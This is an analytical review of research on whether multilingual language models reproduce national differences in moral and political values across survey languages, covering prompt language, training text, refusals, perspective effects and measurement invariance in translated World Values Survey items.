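A model could match each country's survey answers poorly and still preserve the differences between countries. For example, if its answers were two points too permissive everywhere, Egypt and the Netherlands would remain as far apart as they are in the survey. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether prompt language alone preserves those differences.

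The researchers used 13 items that have the same wording in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, a related survey. The items cover whether things such as divorce, tax fraud or the death penalty are justifiable. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the official wording in about 70 survey languages. They asked every question ten times at temperature 1, averaged the replies and never named a country.

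To get a score for a country with several survey languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of interviews in each. In Kazakhstan, 53% of interviews were in Kazakh and 47% in Russian. If the model answered 4 in Kazakh and 6 in Russian, Kazakhstan's score would be 0.53 × 4 + 0.47 × 6 = 4.94. The distance between two countries is then

distance = √(sum of squared differences between their scores / number of items)

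The researchers calculated it once from the survey and once from the model's answers, for every pair among about 90 countries and territories.

The model's answers varied substantially with the language, but languages with similar answers did not group into recognisable families. Agreement with the surveys was highest for English-speaking and Western European countries. In the model's answers, Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries moved closer to much of the rest of the world. Distances within each of the two groups tended to grow slightly, except between countries with the same language.

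Some of this convergence follows from the method. The model's scores are the same for all seven Arab countries, and for all twelve Latin American countries surveyed only in Spanish, however much people's answers differ between those countries. The method also makes scores similar across the two groups. Kenya's score is bound to be close to Britain's because 86% of Kenyan interviews were in English.

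Convergence also depended on the topic. GPT-4o mini condemned bribery, tax fraud, fare dodging and false benefit claims in almost every language, more strongly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, which people in nearly all countries reject, its answers varied more than the survey responses did.

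The eleven countries in *LLMs and Cultural Values* are a useful check because each has a different language, so no two automatically receive the same score. The table shows the coefficient of variation across these countries for some of the same items.

| Justifiability of | Surveys | Language alone | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Casual sex | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
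| Abortion | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Euthanasia | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Divorce | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Suicide | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

On the first five topics, changing the language alone reproduced less than half of the variation between countries, and on abortion and homosexuality less than a fifth. The coefficient somewhat exaggerates the loss for homosexuality, because it is the standard deviation divided by the average, and the models' average was high. Even so, a coefficient of 0.10 on a ten-point scale means a standard deviation of at most 1, compared with about 2.7 in the surveys. Naming the country in English restored some of the variation on all of these topics except divorce.

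The models' answers on suicide varied almost as much between languages as national opinion does between countries. But the correlation between the answers and national opinion was only 0.08, so the models were mostly not more accepting in the languages of the more accepting countries.

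## Why the language of the question changes a model's answers

Any explanation of why a model's answers change with the language of the question has to account for how far they move and how little of that movement follows national opinion. Training text in different languages may express different views, as the population reading assumes. The model may also handle some languages less well than others. It may process every language in a form shaped mainly by English, which would limit any real shift in opinion. Finally, it may refuse to answer, or answer as a machine, more often in some languages than in others.

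### Views in the training text

If text reflects its writers' views, a model should represent a population better when it was trained on more text in that population's language. Kazemi and colleagues tested for this relationship in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They used 21 languages, each matched with one country, and the answers of 29,590 people interviewed in those countries.

OpenAI does not disclose how much of its models' training text is in each language, so the researchers instead used each language's share of the world's websites. This share ranged from 49.7% for English to 0.0001% for Hausa and Shona. They took its logarithm, so that a rise from 0.001% to 0.01% counts as much as a rise from 1% to 10%.

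They counted a model's answer to a question as an error if

|model's average − sample's average| / sample's average ≥ 0.5

If Kenyans interviewed in Swahili averaged 8 and the model answered 4, the difference was 4/8, or 50%, and the answer counted as an error. The error rate for a language is the percentage of questions in that language with such an error.

The error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most. The logarithm of a language's share of websites accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% of the variance in GPT-4 Turbo's. From GPT-4 Turbo to the newer GPT-4o, the error rate for languages with little online text fell by 10 percentage points relative to the others, while the error rate for American English rose.

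Kazemi and colleagues call the 50% threshold arbitrary and also tried others. The relationship between the amount of online text in a language and its error rate grew stronger as the threshold rose to about 60%, then weakened. At a 10% threshold, nearly every language had a high error rate, so the amount of online text mattered less for small errors than for large ones.

Whatever percentage is used as the cutoff, the size of an error depends on the direction of the scale. Suppose a sample averages 2 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 3. The difference is 50%, which counts as an error. If the same scale ran the other way, the sample would average 9 and the model would answer 8, a difference of 11%. On the questions about what is justifiable, low numbers mean rejection, so the rule is strictest for populations that reject the thing in question. Germany averages 7.9 on homosexuality,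 and a model could answer anything from 4 to 10 without an error. For a country that averages 1.5, any answer of 2.25 or more is an error. This may explain part of the extra error on ethical values that the researchers found for languages with little online text. The other two topics where results for those languages were clearly worse were security and political regimes.

Rich countries also tend to have more websites. The researchers did not control for income or for cultural similarity to wealthy countries, and they describe their result as a correlation. They suggest that extra training for English, German and Japanese may explain those languages' especially low error rates. But in the eleven-country comparison, models' answers resembled American, German and Japanese opinion whatever the prompt language. A model with that tendency would have low error rates for these three countries even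 if it had learned nothing from German or Japanese text. Asking GPT-4o about all 21 countries in English would have helped to separate the two explanations. If the error rates had followed the website shares just as closely, the prompt language could not have explained the correlation.

A large amount of text may also misrepresent the people who speak the language. Kazemi and colleagues left Mandarin out of their main results, partly because the Chinese survey lacked many of the questions. In an earlier version of the analysis, Mandarin tied for the highest error rate among languages with plentiful online text. The researchers attribute this to censorship and poor-quality Chinese training text. Their explanation is plausible, but excluding a language that fits badly probably also makes the overall relationship look stronger. They add that the people who write most online often differ from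 the rest of the population in age, class and gender, which limits what any model could learn about national opinion from websites.

Rystrøm and colleagues used Danish and Dutch to test where a model's opinions come from. If they come from text in the prompt's language, answers in Danish should be closer to Danish opinion than to American opinion. If they come from the later stage of training, when developers shape the model's behaviour using mostly English examples, the answers should stay closer to American opinion.

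The researchers tested Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. For each topic, they calculated the proportion of a model's invented respondents who were in favour. Their alignment score is the Spearman correlation between these proportions and the survey's, which measures how closely the two agree on the order of the topics from most to least supported. For each model and language, they estimated how much higher the score was for the United States than for the countries where people speak the language natively.

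Five of the six models agreed more with Americans when prompted in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. The amount of text in each language could explain why Portuguese did better than Danish, but Dutch did worse than Danish despite having far more speakers. Dutch and American opinion are quite similar on World Values Survey questions, so a small error can change which of the two a model appears to match. The results don't rule out either explanation.

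### Weaker command of the language

A model that understands Danish less well than English should give noisier answers in Danish, and noise can change a score in a predictable direction. If a share e of the replies falls at random on the scale, then

average answer = (1 − e) × average of the other replies + e × midpoint of the scale

If 30% of a model's replies are random, an average of 8.7 on a ten-point scale, whose midpoint is 5.5, drops to 7.74. The model is then closer to a country that averages 4 and further from one that averages 9, so on questions where a model is very permissive, noise can look like a move towards more conservative populations. Random replies are less likely to distort a correlation across items. If the share of random replies is the same for every question and the items have a common scale, all the averages shrink towards the midpoint in proportion, and the correlation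 stays the same.

Rystrøm and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts and found noisier answers outside English. They made five versions of each of 35 topics and ten versions of the instructions, then drew 300 of the 1,750 combinations. *LLMs and Cultural Values* repeated identical prompts and found hardly any such difference between languages. A model with a weaker command of a language may therefore be more sensitive to wording in that language, but no more erratic when the wording stays the same.

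To find out whether greater skill in a language improves agreement with its speakers, Rystrøm and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects regression:

alignment score = a + 0.62 × consistency + b × capability + random error

Consistency is the correlation between a model's scores on the same topics when the researchers repeat the questions. Capability is the model's average result on three or four standard tests in the language, such as reading comprehension or knowledge of Danish idioms. The slope b has a separate value for each combination of model family and language. The starting level a differs between models, and the regression treats the six levels as draws from a normal distribution to account for the dependence between repeated results from one model.

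For the Gemma family, the slope b was positive and statistically significant in all four languages, so the more capable models agreed better with the speakers. The OpenAI results were mixed. The p-value in the table is the probability of a slope at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no relationship.

| Language | Slope b, OpenAI models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 0.04 |
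| Portuguese | 0.089 | 0.10 |
| Danish | 0.009 | 0.89 |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.004 |

Rystrøm and colleagues added a third family, AI2's OLMo models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in the version published in September 2025. The OLMo results were also inconsistent, and the researchers conclude that better language skills do not reliably lead to better agreement.

That conclusion is sound as a warning to developers but weaker as evidence about causes, because each slope is based on only three models. The next table averages the test results the paper lists. The tests differ between languages, so figures can be compared only within a column.

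| Model | English | Danish | Dutch | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 37 | 30 | 40 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 61 | 59 | 53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69 | 66 | 65 | 64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60 | 67 | 60 | 72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88 | 74 | 72 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 74 | 71 | 87 |

In Danish, the Gemma models' capability scores range from 30 to 66 and the OpenAI models' only from 67 to 74, which makes a relationship between capability and agreement with public opinion much harder to detect among the OpenAI models. In Dutch, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have almost the same capability, yet GPT-4o agreed noticeably better with Dutch opinion. The negative slope for Dutch therefore comes almost entirely from the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other two. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that capability may help only up to a threshold, after which other things matter more. This would explain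 why the Gemma models gained and the OpenAI models mostly did not, but the narrow range of the OpenAI scores would also explain it.

The regression also holds consistency constant. If greater skill makes a model more consistent, and greater consistency raises its score, the consistency coefficient of 0.62 captures that benefit, and the slope b measures only what skill adds in other ways. So even if b is near zero, weak language skills could still lower agreement by adding noise.

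Some of the effect of consistency is purely statistical, because a noisy set of scores cannot correlate strongly with anything. As a rough guide,

highest possible correlation = √(consistency of the model × consistency of the survey)

Resampled survey answers had a consistency between 0.66 and 0.84. If the survey's consistency is 0.80 and the model's is 0.30, the expected correlation between their answers is at most √0.24, or about 0.49, even if the underlying opinions match perfectly. The highest score in the study was around 0.4. The OpenAI models' results in Portuguese also depend on noise. Agreement rose from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo and then fell with GPT-4o, although capability kept rising, and the models' consistency followed roughly the same path.

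Comparing a model before and after further training in a language gives better evidence than comparing different models, because both versions have the same starting point. AceGPT's answers matched Egyptians' answers more closely when it was prompted in Arabic, whereas those of LLaMA-2, the model it was built from, matched less closely. But a model can learn both the language and its writers' views from Arabic text. To separate these effects, researchers could train one copy of a model on Arabic technical manuals and another on the same amount of Arabic journalism and online discussion. If the match with Egyptians' answers improved equally in both copies, language skill would be the more likely cause.

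### English-centred processing

A multilingual model could use the same set of opinions in every language. It could convert a Turkish question into an internal form learned mainly from English, work out an answer in that form, and convert the result back into Turkish. In the simplest version of this idea, answers would differ between languages only because of conversion errors.

The evidence for this from models' behaviour is old and mixed. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites a 2023 study in which English seemed to work like GPT-3.5's native language, and other prompt languages lowered its performance even on tasks that did not depend on language. It also cites research on mBERT, an earlier and much smaller multilingual model, which was more likely to give information from a culture when prompted in that culture's language. This suggests that mBERT stored some factual knowledge separately by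 language.

The survey results count against the simplest version. On the Values Survey Module, changing the prompt language altered the answers more than naming a country in English did, so conversion errors would have to be very large to explain the whole effect. A weaker version fits better, in which the model's knowledge of national differences is mostly in its English-centred part. The prompt language could then change the answers a good deal without making them more accurate. The answers would lean towards the same few countries in every language, and an English prompt that named the country would work best. The eleven-country comparison showed all of these patterns.

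However, other causes could produce the same results. Training a model's behaviour mostly on English examples could create the lean towards the same countries, wherever the model stores its knowledge. Differences between translations could give English prompts their advantage. If the weaker version is right, there is also a risk of stereotyping, because a model that learns about Turkey from English text learns an outsider's view of it, as earlier work cited in *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out.

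The comparisons with the World Values Survey described so far measure only a model's replies or token probabilities, so they cannot show where in the model the differences arise. Interpretability research could, because it examines the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and replying. A researcher could give a model the same survey item in English and Turkish and compare these numbers at each stage. If they were nearly identical midway but the answers still differed, the difference would probably arise as the model converted a shared result into a Turkish reply. If they differed throughout, the researcher could copy the numbers from the English run into the Turkish run and see whether the answer changed to the English one. The test would have to use questions about values, because a model could share facts across languages without sharing opinions.

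### Missing answers

A model's average can also change because it answers fewer questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports the percentage of prompts that produced a valid reply, one that the researchers could place on the scale. The table shows some results for prompts that asked for a human perspective and named no country.

| Prompt language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average, ten models |
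|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Japanese | 96% | 92% | 83% | 100% | 97% |
| Hindi | 100% | 64% | 96% | 88% | 94% |
| Chinese | 42% | 70% | 92% | 91% | 89% |
| Persian | 96% | 36% | 72% | 89% | 89% |
| Russian | 38% | 78% | 73% | 100% | 88% |

The gaps in response rates seem to depend on the particular combination of model and language, and weak language skills do not explain them. GPT-3.5 gave a valid reply to every prompt in Hindi but to only 68% of those in English. It answered far more often than GPT-4 in Persian and far less often in Russian. Qwen answered every prompt in all eleven languages, and DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered nearly all of them.

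Sometimes a model replied that it had no personal values, misunderstood the question, or expressed a clear opinion that did not fit the scale. On topics such as suicide, safety training probably caused some of the refusals. The question about pride in one's nationality received the fewest valid replies, followed by the one about abortion. When a model gave a range, such as "between 5 and 7", the researchers recorded the midpoint, so a model that hedges more in one language will appear more moderate in it.

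Missing replies bias an average if they would have differed from the others. The size of the bias is

average of valid replies − average of all replies = (1 − valid share) × (average of valid replies − average of missing replies)

where the missing replies are those the model would have given if it had answered. Suppose that on a ten-point question GPT-4's missing replies would have been two points lower than its valid ones. With 91% valid, as in English, the average is 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 too high. With 36% valid, as in Persian, it is 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 too high. The two languages then appear to differ by 1.1 points, although the model's tendencies are the same in both.

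The effect can raise or lower an alignment score. In this example, the score for Persian would improve if Iranians gave higher ratings than the model and worsen if they gave lower ones.

A model can also fail to answer some questions, which changes the set of questions its score is based on. For example, a model that scores 0.85 on each of eight ordinary questions and 0.65 on each of two sensitive ones averages 0.81 if it answers all ten and 0.85 if it skips the sensitive ones. Switching to a language in which it skips them would appear to raise agreement by 0.04, more than the average gain from using the survey language for any of the ten countries in the study by Liu and colleagues.

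*LLMs and Cultural Values* averaged the valid replies from twelve runs of each prompt. It dropped a result only if all twelve replies were invalid, which happened in 0.6% of cases, so an average of one reply could count as much as an average of twelve. This matters most for GPT-4, whose replies to prompts that named the country were valid 96% of the time in English but only 82% in the survey languages. Most of the other models had few missing replies, and English with a country instruction also worked best for them, so missing replies cannot explain that result.

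When a model leaves some questions unanswered, researchers can partly correct the comparison by scoring both languages on only the questions it answered in both. They can also calculate limits on the average by giving every missing reply first the lowest possible value and then the highest. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the valid replies average 0.5, the average for all replies lies between 0.46 and 0.55 when 91% are valid. When 36% are valid, it lies between 0.18 and 0.82, a range too wide to show whether the language made a difference.

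### Answering as a human or as an AI

A model can give a valid reply from the wrong perspective, as with GPT-4's conflicting answers about leisure. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the two Claude models and Gemini were among the models more inclined to answer as an AI.

Suppose a model rates leisure 1 when it answers as a person and 4 when it answers as an AI. If it answered as an AI in 10% of English replies and 40% of Persian ones, its average would be 1.3 in English and 2.2 in Persian. A researcher could easily mistake this for a difference in how much English and Persian speakers value leisure. The study did not measure whether switching between the two perspectives depends on language, but it notes that most earlier research used prompts with no stated perspective.

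Asking for a human perspective reduces the problem but can affect how often a model answers. GPT-4's share of valid replies rose from 55% to 75%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 86% to 71%. The prompts with a perspective also began by acknowledging that the model was an AI and asking it not to repeat this, so the perspective alone may not explain the change. Without such an instruction, the switching is hard to detect afterwards, because survey prompts usually ask for a number with no explanation, and the number doesn't show whether the model answered as an AI or as a person.

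## Measurement invariance in translated human surveys

Comparisons between models and national samples usually treat the sample's answers as a fixed target, although translation can shift those answers too. Survey researchers have a statistical model of these shifts and tests to detect them. Value indexes built from the World Values Survey often fail the tests, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

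### A model of one answer

The model splits a person's answer to an item into parts:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is what the researcher wants to measure, such as support for military rule, and nobody can observe it directly. The loading is the number of points by which the answer rises when the attitude rises by one. The intercept is the answer the model predicts for a person whose attitude is zero. The error covers everything else that affects one person's answer, and it averages out over a large sample. Every item has its own intercept and loading, and both can differ between groups of respondents. For a whole group,

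average answer = intercept + loading × average attitude

Suppose two language groups have the same average attitude, 4, and the loading is 1 in both. The intercept is 0 in the first language and −1 in the second, where the translator chose a harsher word that lowers every answer by one point. The average answers are 0 + 1 × 4 = 4 and −1 + 1 × 4 = 3. A researcher who compares these averages will report a difference in opinion that doesn't exist.

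The harsher word doesn't affect comparisons within each group. People with attitudes of 6 and 2 answer 6 and 2 in the first language and 5 and 1 in the second, so they are four points apart in both. A change in the loading also distorts comparisons within a group. If a vague translation halves the loading to 0.5, with an intercept of 0, the same two people answer 3 and 1, which are only two points apart. Anything related to the attitude, such as education or religion, will then seem to matter half as much.

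Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one above it in the table.

| Level | Must be the same in every group | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which attitude | Whether the attitude has the same structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the attitude is related to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average attitudes |

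The harsher word in the example breaks scalar invariance but leaves metric invariance intact. Ranking countries by their average attitudes requires scalar invariance. *How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) points out that the errors that arise without it may still be smaller than the real differences between countries, but a researcher can hardly judge this without running the tests.

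### How researchers test for invariance

The tests need several items about the same attitude, because they detect an item with a faulty translation by comparing it with the others. For example, three items might all have a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0 in language A.

| Average answers | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Language B, fault in item 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
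| Language B, fault in all three items | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When only item 3 is faulty, the averages in language B are two 4s and a 3. No single average attitude can produce those figures if the intercepts are equal in both languages, so the assumption of equal intercepts fits badly, which alerts the researcher to the problem. When the fault affects all three items equally, the assumption fits perfectly, with an average attitude of 3 in language B. A real difference in opinion would produce exactly the same figures. Passing the test therefore does not rule out a bias that all the items share, which could come from the answer options, if the word for "agree" is stronger in one language, or from a response style, a habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever the question.

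Researchers test measurement invariance with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the model to all groups at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ, then requiring equal loadings, then requiring equal intercepts as well. At each step they check how closely the model's implied averages and correlations match the data.

Researchers commonly measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 for a good model, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is close to 0. They usually want a CFI of at least 0.90 or 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.05. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, cites a rule that a level of invariance fails if its extra conditions lower the CFI by more than 0.01 and raise the RMSEA by more than 0.015. A significance test of the change in fit is less useful because, in samples of many thousands,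 it rejects invariance over trivial differences.

Full scalar invariance is rare when a survey covers many countries, so researchers often accept partial invariance, which requires equal loadings and intercepts on only two items per attitude. In the case with one faulty translation, the researcher would give item 3 its own intercept in language B, and items 1 and 2 would correctly put both groups at 4. But the same answers could arise if the average attitude in language B were 3 and the translations of items 1 and 2 were too easy to agree with, so the researcher has to assume that most of the items are sound.

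Approximate invariance lets every loading and intercept differ slightly between groups. In a Bayesian factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance how large these differences are likely to be, and the analysis combines this expectation with the data. A variance of 0.01 for the differences means a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of them should lie within 0.2 of zero. With a variance of 0.05, about 95% should lie within 0.44. According to simulations that Sokolov cites, differences of this size do not seriously bias estimates of average attitudes. The approach suits data with many small differences, but not the single large difference that a badly translated item is more likely to cause.

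### Translation faults in real items

Some translation faults are large enough to find without factor analysis. In a 2014 note for Good Authority, a political science website, the sociologist Charles Kurzman examined World Values Survey results on whether it would be good to have the army rule. He translated the questionnaires back into English for countries where support was extremely high or changed very quickly.

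| Country | Earlier wording | Support | Later wording | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | The role of the military (2001) | 99% | Not found (2006) | About a third |
| Iran | Strong government (2000) | Five-sixths | Military government (2007) | About a third |
| Albania | Having military rules (1998) | Five-sixths | Having a military regime (2002) | One-eighth |
| Indonesia | Having clear rules concerning the armed forces (2001) | 96% | The same without "clear" (2006) | 95% |
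| Jordan | Army rule (2001) | 59% | Army rule (2007) | 74% |

In Jordan, the result rose by 15 points even though the wording stayed the same. The falls in Vietnam, Iran and Albania were three to five times as large. Kurzman could not find the later Vietnamese questionnaire, so his explanation for Vietnam is partly an inference, but other items support it. For example, the 2001 Vietnamese version asked about "the role of a leader", while the English asks about a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. Approval fell from 99% in 2001 to 9% in 2006.

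In 2001 almost everyone in the Vietnamese sample also approved of the roles of experts and a democratic political system. When nearly all respondents give the same answer to every question, the answers can hardly depend on their attitudes. The translation probably lowered the loadings as well as raising the intercepts, so subtracting a constant from the Vietnamese results would not correct them.

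Smaller changes in wording can also affect answers. In Peru, the share of people who chose unselfishness as an important quality for children rose from 16% in 1996 to 50% in 2001, after its translation changed from "thinking of others, altruism" to "solidarity".

A literal translation is not always the best one. Kurzman describes work by Jon Mellon on an item about a society in which ideas count more than money. The Polish and Russian versions use the word for "ideals", and the Chinese version uses a word that usually means "spirit". Kurzman concedes that these words may express the contrast with money better than "ideas" would.

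The item on casual sex shows how translation can change which behaviour respondents are asked about. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that the German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. The Arabic wording therefore covers sex between long-term unmarried partners, while the German does not. People with identical views could give different answers in the two languages. This was also one of the items on which models followed national differences best when only the prompt language changed, perhaps partly because models and respondents were reacting to the same change of wording.

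### Pairs of countries with and without a shared language

Individual translation faults do not show how much translation harms comparisons in general. Davidov and De Beuckelaer therefore compared pairs of populations surveyed in the same language with pairs surveyed in different languages. If translation harms comparisons, invariance should hold more often for the same-language pairs.

They used 21 items on human values from the European Social Survey, based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each item describes a person, for example someone who likes surprises and looks for new things to do, and respondents say on a six-point scale how much they are like that person. The data came from 16,915 people in 2004–2005 and 16,992 in 2006–2007. They covered ten populations:

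- Britain and Ireland, in English
- France and the French-speaking parts of Belgium and Switzerland
- Germany, Austria and the German-speaking part of Switzerland
- the Netherlands and the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium

Schwartz's theory has ten values, but the items could not separate all of them, so the researchers merged closely related ones, such as power and achievement. They then tested all ten populations together.

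| Condition | CFI, 2004–2005 | CFI, 2006–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.903 | 0.906 |
| Metric | 0.890 | 0.893 |
| Partial metric | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| Partial scalar | 0.853 | 0.854 |

Davidov and De Beuckelaer accepted partial metric invariance but rejected even partial scalar invariance, so the ten populations' average values cannot be safely compared. The rejection depends on the CFI, because the RMSEA rose by only 0.003 in each round when they added the scalar conditions, far less than the 0.015 in the rule Sokolov cites. But the RMSEA is lenient in large samples. In a simulation Sokolov describes, a cut-off of 0.05 almost never rejected even badly wrong models once the samples reached 800 people.

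Invariance is harder to establish across ten populations than across two, so the researchers also tested pairs. They drew 30 random pairs with different languages and used all 16 pairs with a shared language, counting each round separately. In every pair, at least some values reached partial scalar invariance. The table shows how many pairs had values that did not reach it.

| Values without partial scalar invariance | Different languages | Same language |
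|---|---|---|
| At least one | 22 of 30 (73%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| At least two | 10 of 30 (33%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Three or more | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0 of 16 (0%) |

Pairs with a shared language did better on every measure, but the number of pairs is small. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a gap in this direction at least as wide as the one between 73% and 50% about one time in ten. The pairs are not independent, because the same ten populations appear repeatedly.

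The advantage also depends heavily on which language the pairs shared. All four pairs that shared English or Dutch reached partial scalar invariance on every value. Of the 12 pairs that shared French or German, eight (67%) failed on at least one value. That failure rate is hardly better than the rate for pairs with different languages, although none of the 12 failed on three or more values.

Same-language pairs also share other things. Britain and Ireland are neighbours with a long shared history, which might lead British and Irish respondents to understand a question about tradition in similar ways. Davidov and De Beuckelaer acknowledge that they could not separate language from the rest of culture. They cite a study of one multinational company's employees in which scalar invariance held among English speakers in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States but never across languages.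 Those countries are far apart but culturally close.

The study moderately supports the view that translation reduces comparability, even in a survey with rigorous translation procedures. It also shows that a shared language does not guarantee invariance.

### Value indexes in the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey covers a much wider range of societies, and its value indexes have done worse in these tests. The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested several in 2016. According to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), Alemán and Woods found that the survey's value orientations lacked both configural and metric invariance except among advanced post-industrial democracies.

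That result does not cover every country separately. Sokolov reports that Alemán and Woods could not get a model of all 98 countries to converge, meaning the software found no stable solution. For emancipative values, they reported results for four groups of countries, three of them Western and the fourth sub-Saharan Africa. *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (Rudnev, 2016) describes the same problem in a similar test that Rudnev tried with Hermann Dülmer. Rudnev blames the amount of non-invariance in the data. He may be right, but such models often fail to converge simply because they contain many groups.

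Sokolov examined the index of emancipative values in more detail. The political scientist Christian Welzel built it from 12 items to measure how much people value freedom of choice and equal opportunities. It has four components:

- autonomy, from the qualities people want children to learn
- equality, from items on women and men
- choice, from the items on whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable
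- voice, from the priority people give to such things as protecting freedom of speech

Sokolov avoided the problem of too many groups by sorting the countries into the ten cultural zones that Welzel had defined. He reasoned that if the index did not work the same way across the zones, it could not do so across all the countries inside them. For wave 6, the model with all 12 items did not fit well in any zone. Every zone had at least one item with a standardised loading below 0.30, a common minimum, and some loadings were negative. To reach a solution, he had to drop the item on freedom of speech in five zones. In three Western zones he also had to drop the item on whether men should have priority when jobs are scarce.

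The index therefore failed at the configural level, and Sokolov concludes that nobody should use it for cross-national comparisons. The question format may explain part of the failure, because the autonomy and voice items ask people to rank or select from a list, and ordinary factor analysis handles such answers badly. But the equality component failed too, even though its items have ordinary response scales.

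Only "choice" passed the configural test in all ten zones, but it failed the standard tests of the higher levels. Its CFI fell from 1.000 to 0.911 when the loadings were held equal across zones, and to 0.557 when the intercepts were held equal too. The initial 1.000 was guaranteed, because a model with three items and one attitude has just enough free parameters to fit any data exactly.

Tests of approximate invariance gave a more favourable result. With a variance of 0.01, the choice component passed across the ten zones except when Sokolov used the item on homosexuality to fix the scale. With a variance of 0.05, it passed whichever item he used. Across individual countries, at the same variance of 0.05, it passed in waves 1, 2, 3 and 5, failed in wave 4 and gave a mixed result in wave 6.

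The countries that fitted worst in waves 4 and 6, including Algeria, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, all have Muslim majorities. In most of these samples, answers about homosexuality were only loosely related to answers about divorce and abortion. Sokolov argues that Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits divorce and abortion in some circumstances, so people form a separate opinion on homosexuality. If so, the test failed because opinions on these issues are related differently in these countries, and a perfect translation would not have changed the result. The statistics alone do not show whether this or a faulty translation caused the failure.

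Correcting for non-invariance made a modest difference to the choice component. The countries' raw and corrected averages correlated at 0.905 to 0.935 in waves 3, 5 and 6, and at 0.817 in wave 4. Sokolov also repeated an earlier analysis of people's willingness to fight for their country. People in countries with high scores on choice were less willing to fight, but the raw averages overstated the strength of this relationship by about 13%.

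Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, tested two other measures from the survey, one of liberal and one of authoritarian notions of democracy. The measure of liberal notions reached configural and partial metric invariance but not scalar invariance, though a newer method still recovered its country averages fairly precisely. The measure of authoritarian notions did not reach even configural invariance.

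### The dispute over what a failed test means

Welzel and his colleagues think researchers give these tests too much weight. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, a response to Alemán and Woods, Welzel and Inglehart (2016) propose judging an index mainly by its external linkage, meaning whether countries' scores relate to outside facts, such as their political institutions, as theory predicts. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel objects that tests of internal coherence lead scholars to discard an index even when it has strong and meaningful links of this kind.

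*Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2021) adds that survey items can seem less closely related in one country than in others even if people there understand them exactly as others do. This happens when nearly everyone in the country answers close to one end of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate with other answers.

A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose people say only whether divorce and homosexuality are justifiable, and everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce. In one country half the people accept both and the rest accept neither, so the correlation between the two answers is 1. In another, 30% accept divorce and 5% accept homosexuality. The correlation is

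(0.05 − 0.30 × 0.05) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.35

The percentages in the second country differ so much that no higher correlation is possible. A researcher could easily mistake this for a difference in how people understand the questions.

The argument applies to some of Sokolov's results. His Bayesian analysis treated the ten-point answers about homosexuality, divorce and abortion as normally distributed, although he notes that in most countries they pile up at 1 or have several peaks. The weak link between homosexuality and the other two items in Muslim-majority countries may therefore come partly from answers piling up at the end of the scale. Perhaps the item on men's priority for jobs fails in Western zones for a similar reason, if very few people there agree with it.

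But the arithmetic does not explain every failure. Researchers can use models that treat each answer as a rough record of an underlying attitude with no upper or lower limit. In the example, such a model would show that the two opinions are as closely related as possible in both countries. Sokolov used a method for ordered categories when he tested the whole index, and the index still failed. And a Vietnamese question about "the role of the military" differs in meaning from one about army rule, wherever the answers fall on the scale.

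Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, consider several of Welzel's key arguments conceptually and statistically wrong. One of their objections is to how Welzel's side treats value indexes as formative measures. In a formative measure, the items define the index, much as income, savings and property might define wealth, and they need not be closely related. Invariance tests assume a reflective measure, in which an attitude causes the answers, so the answers should be related to one another. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's side gives too little theoretical reason for treating the indexes as formative and ignores how hard formative measures are to validate.

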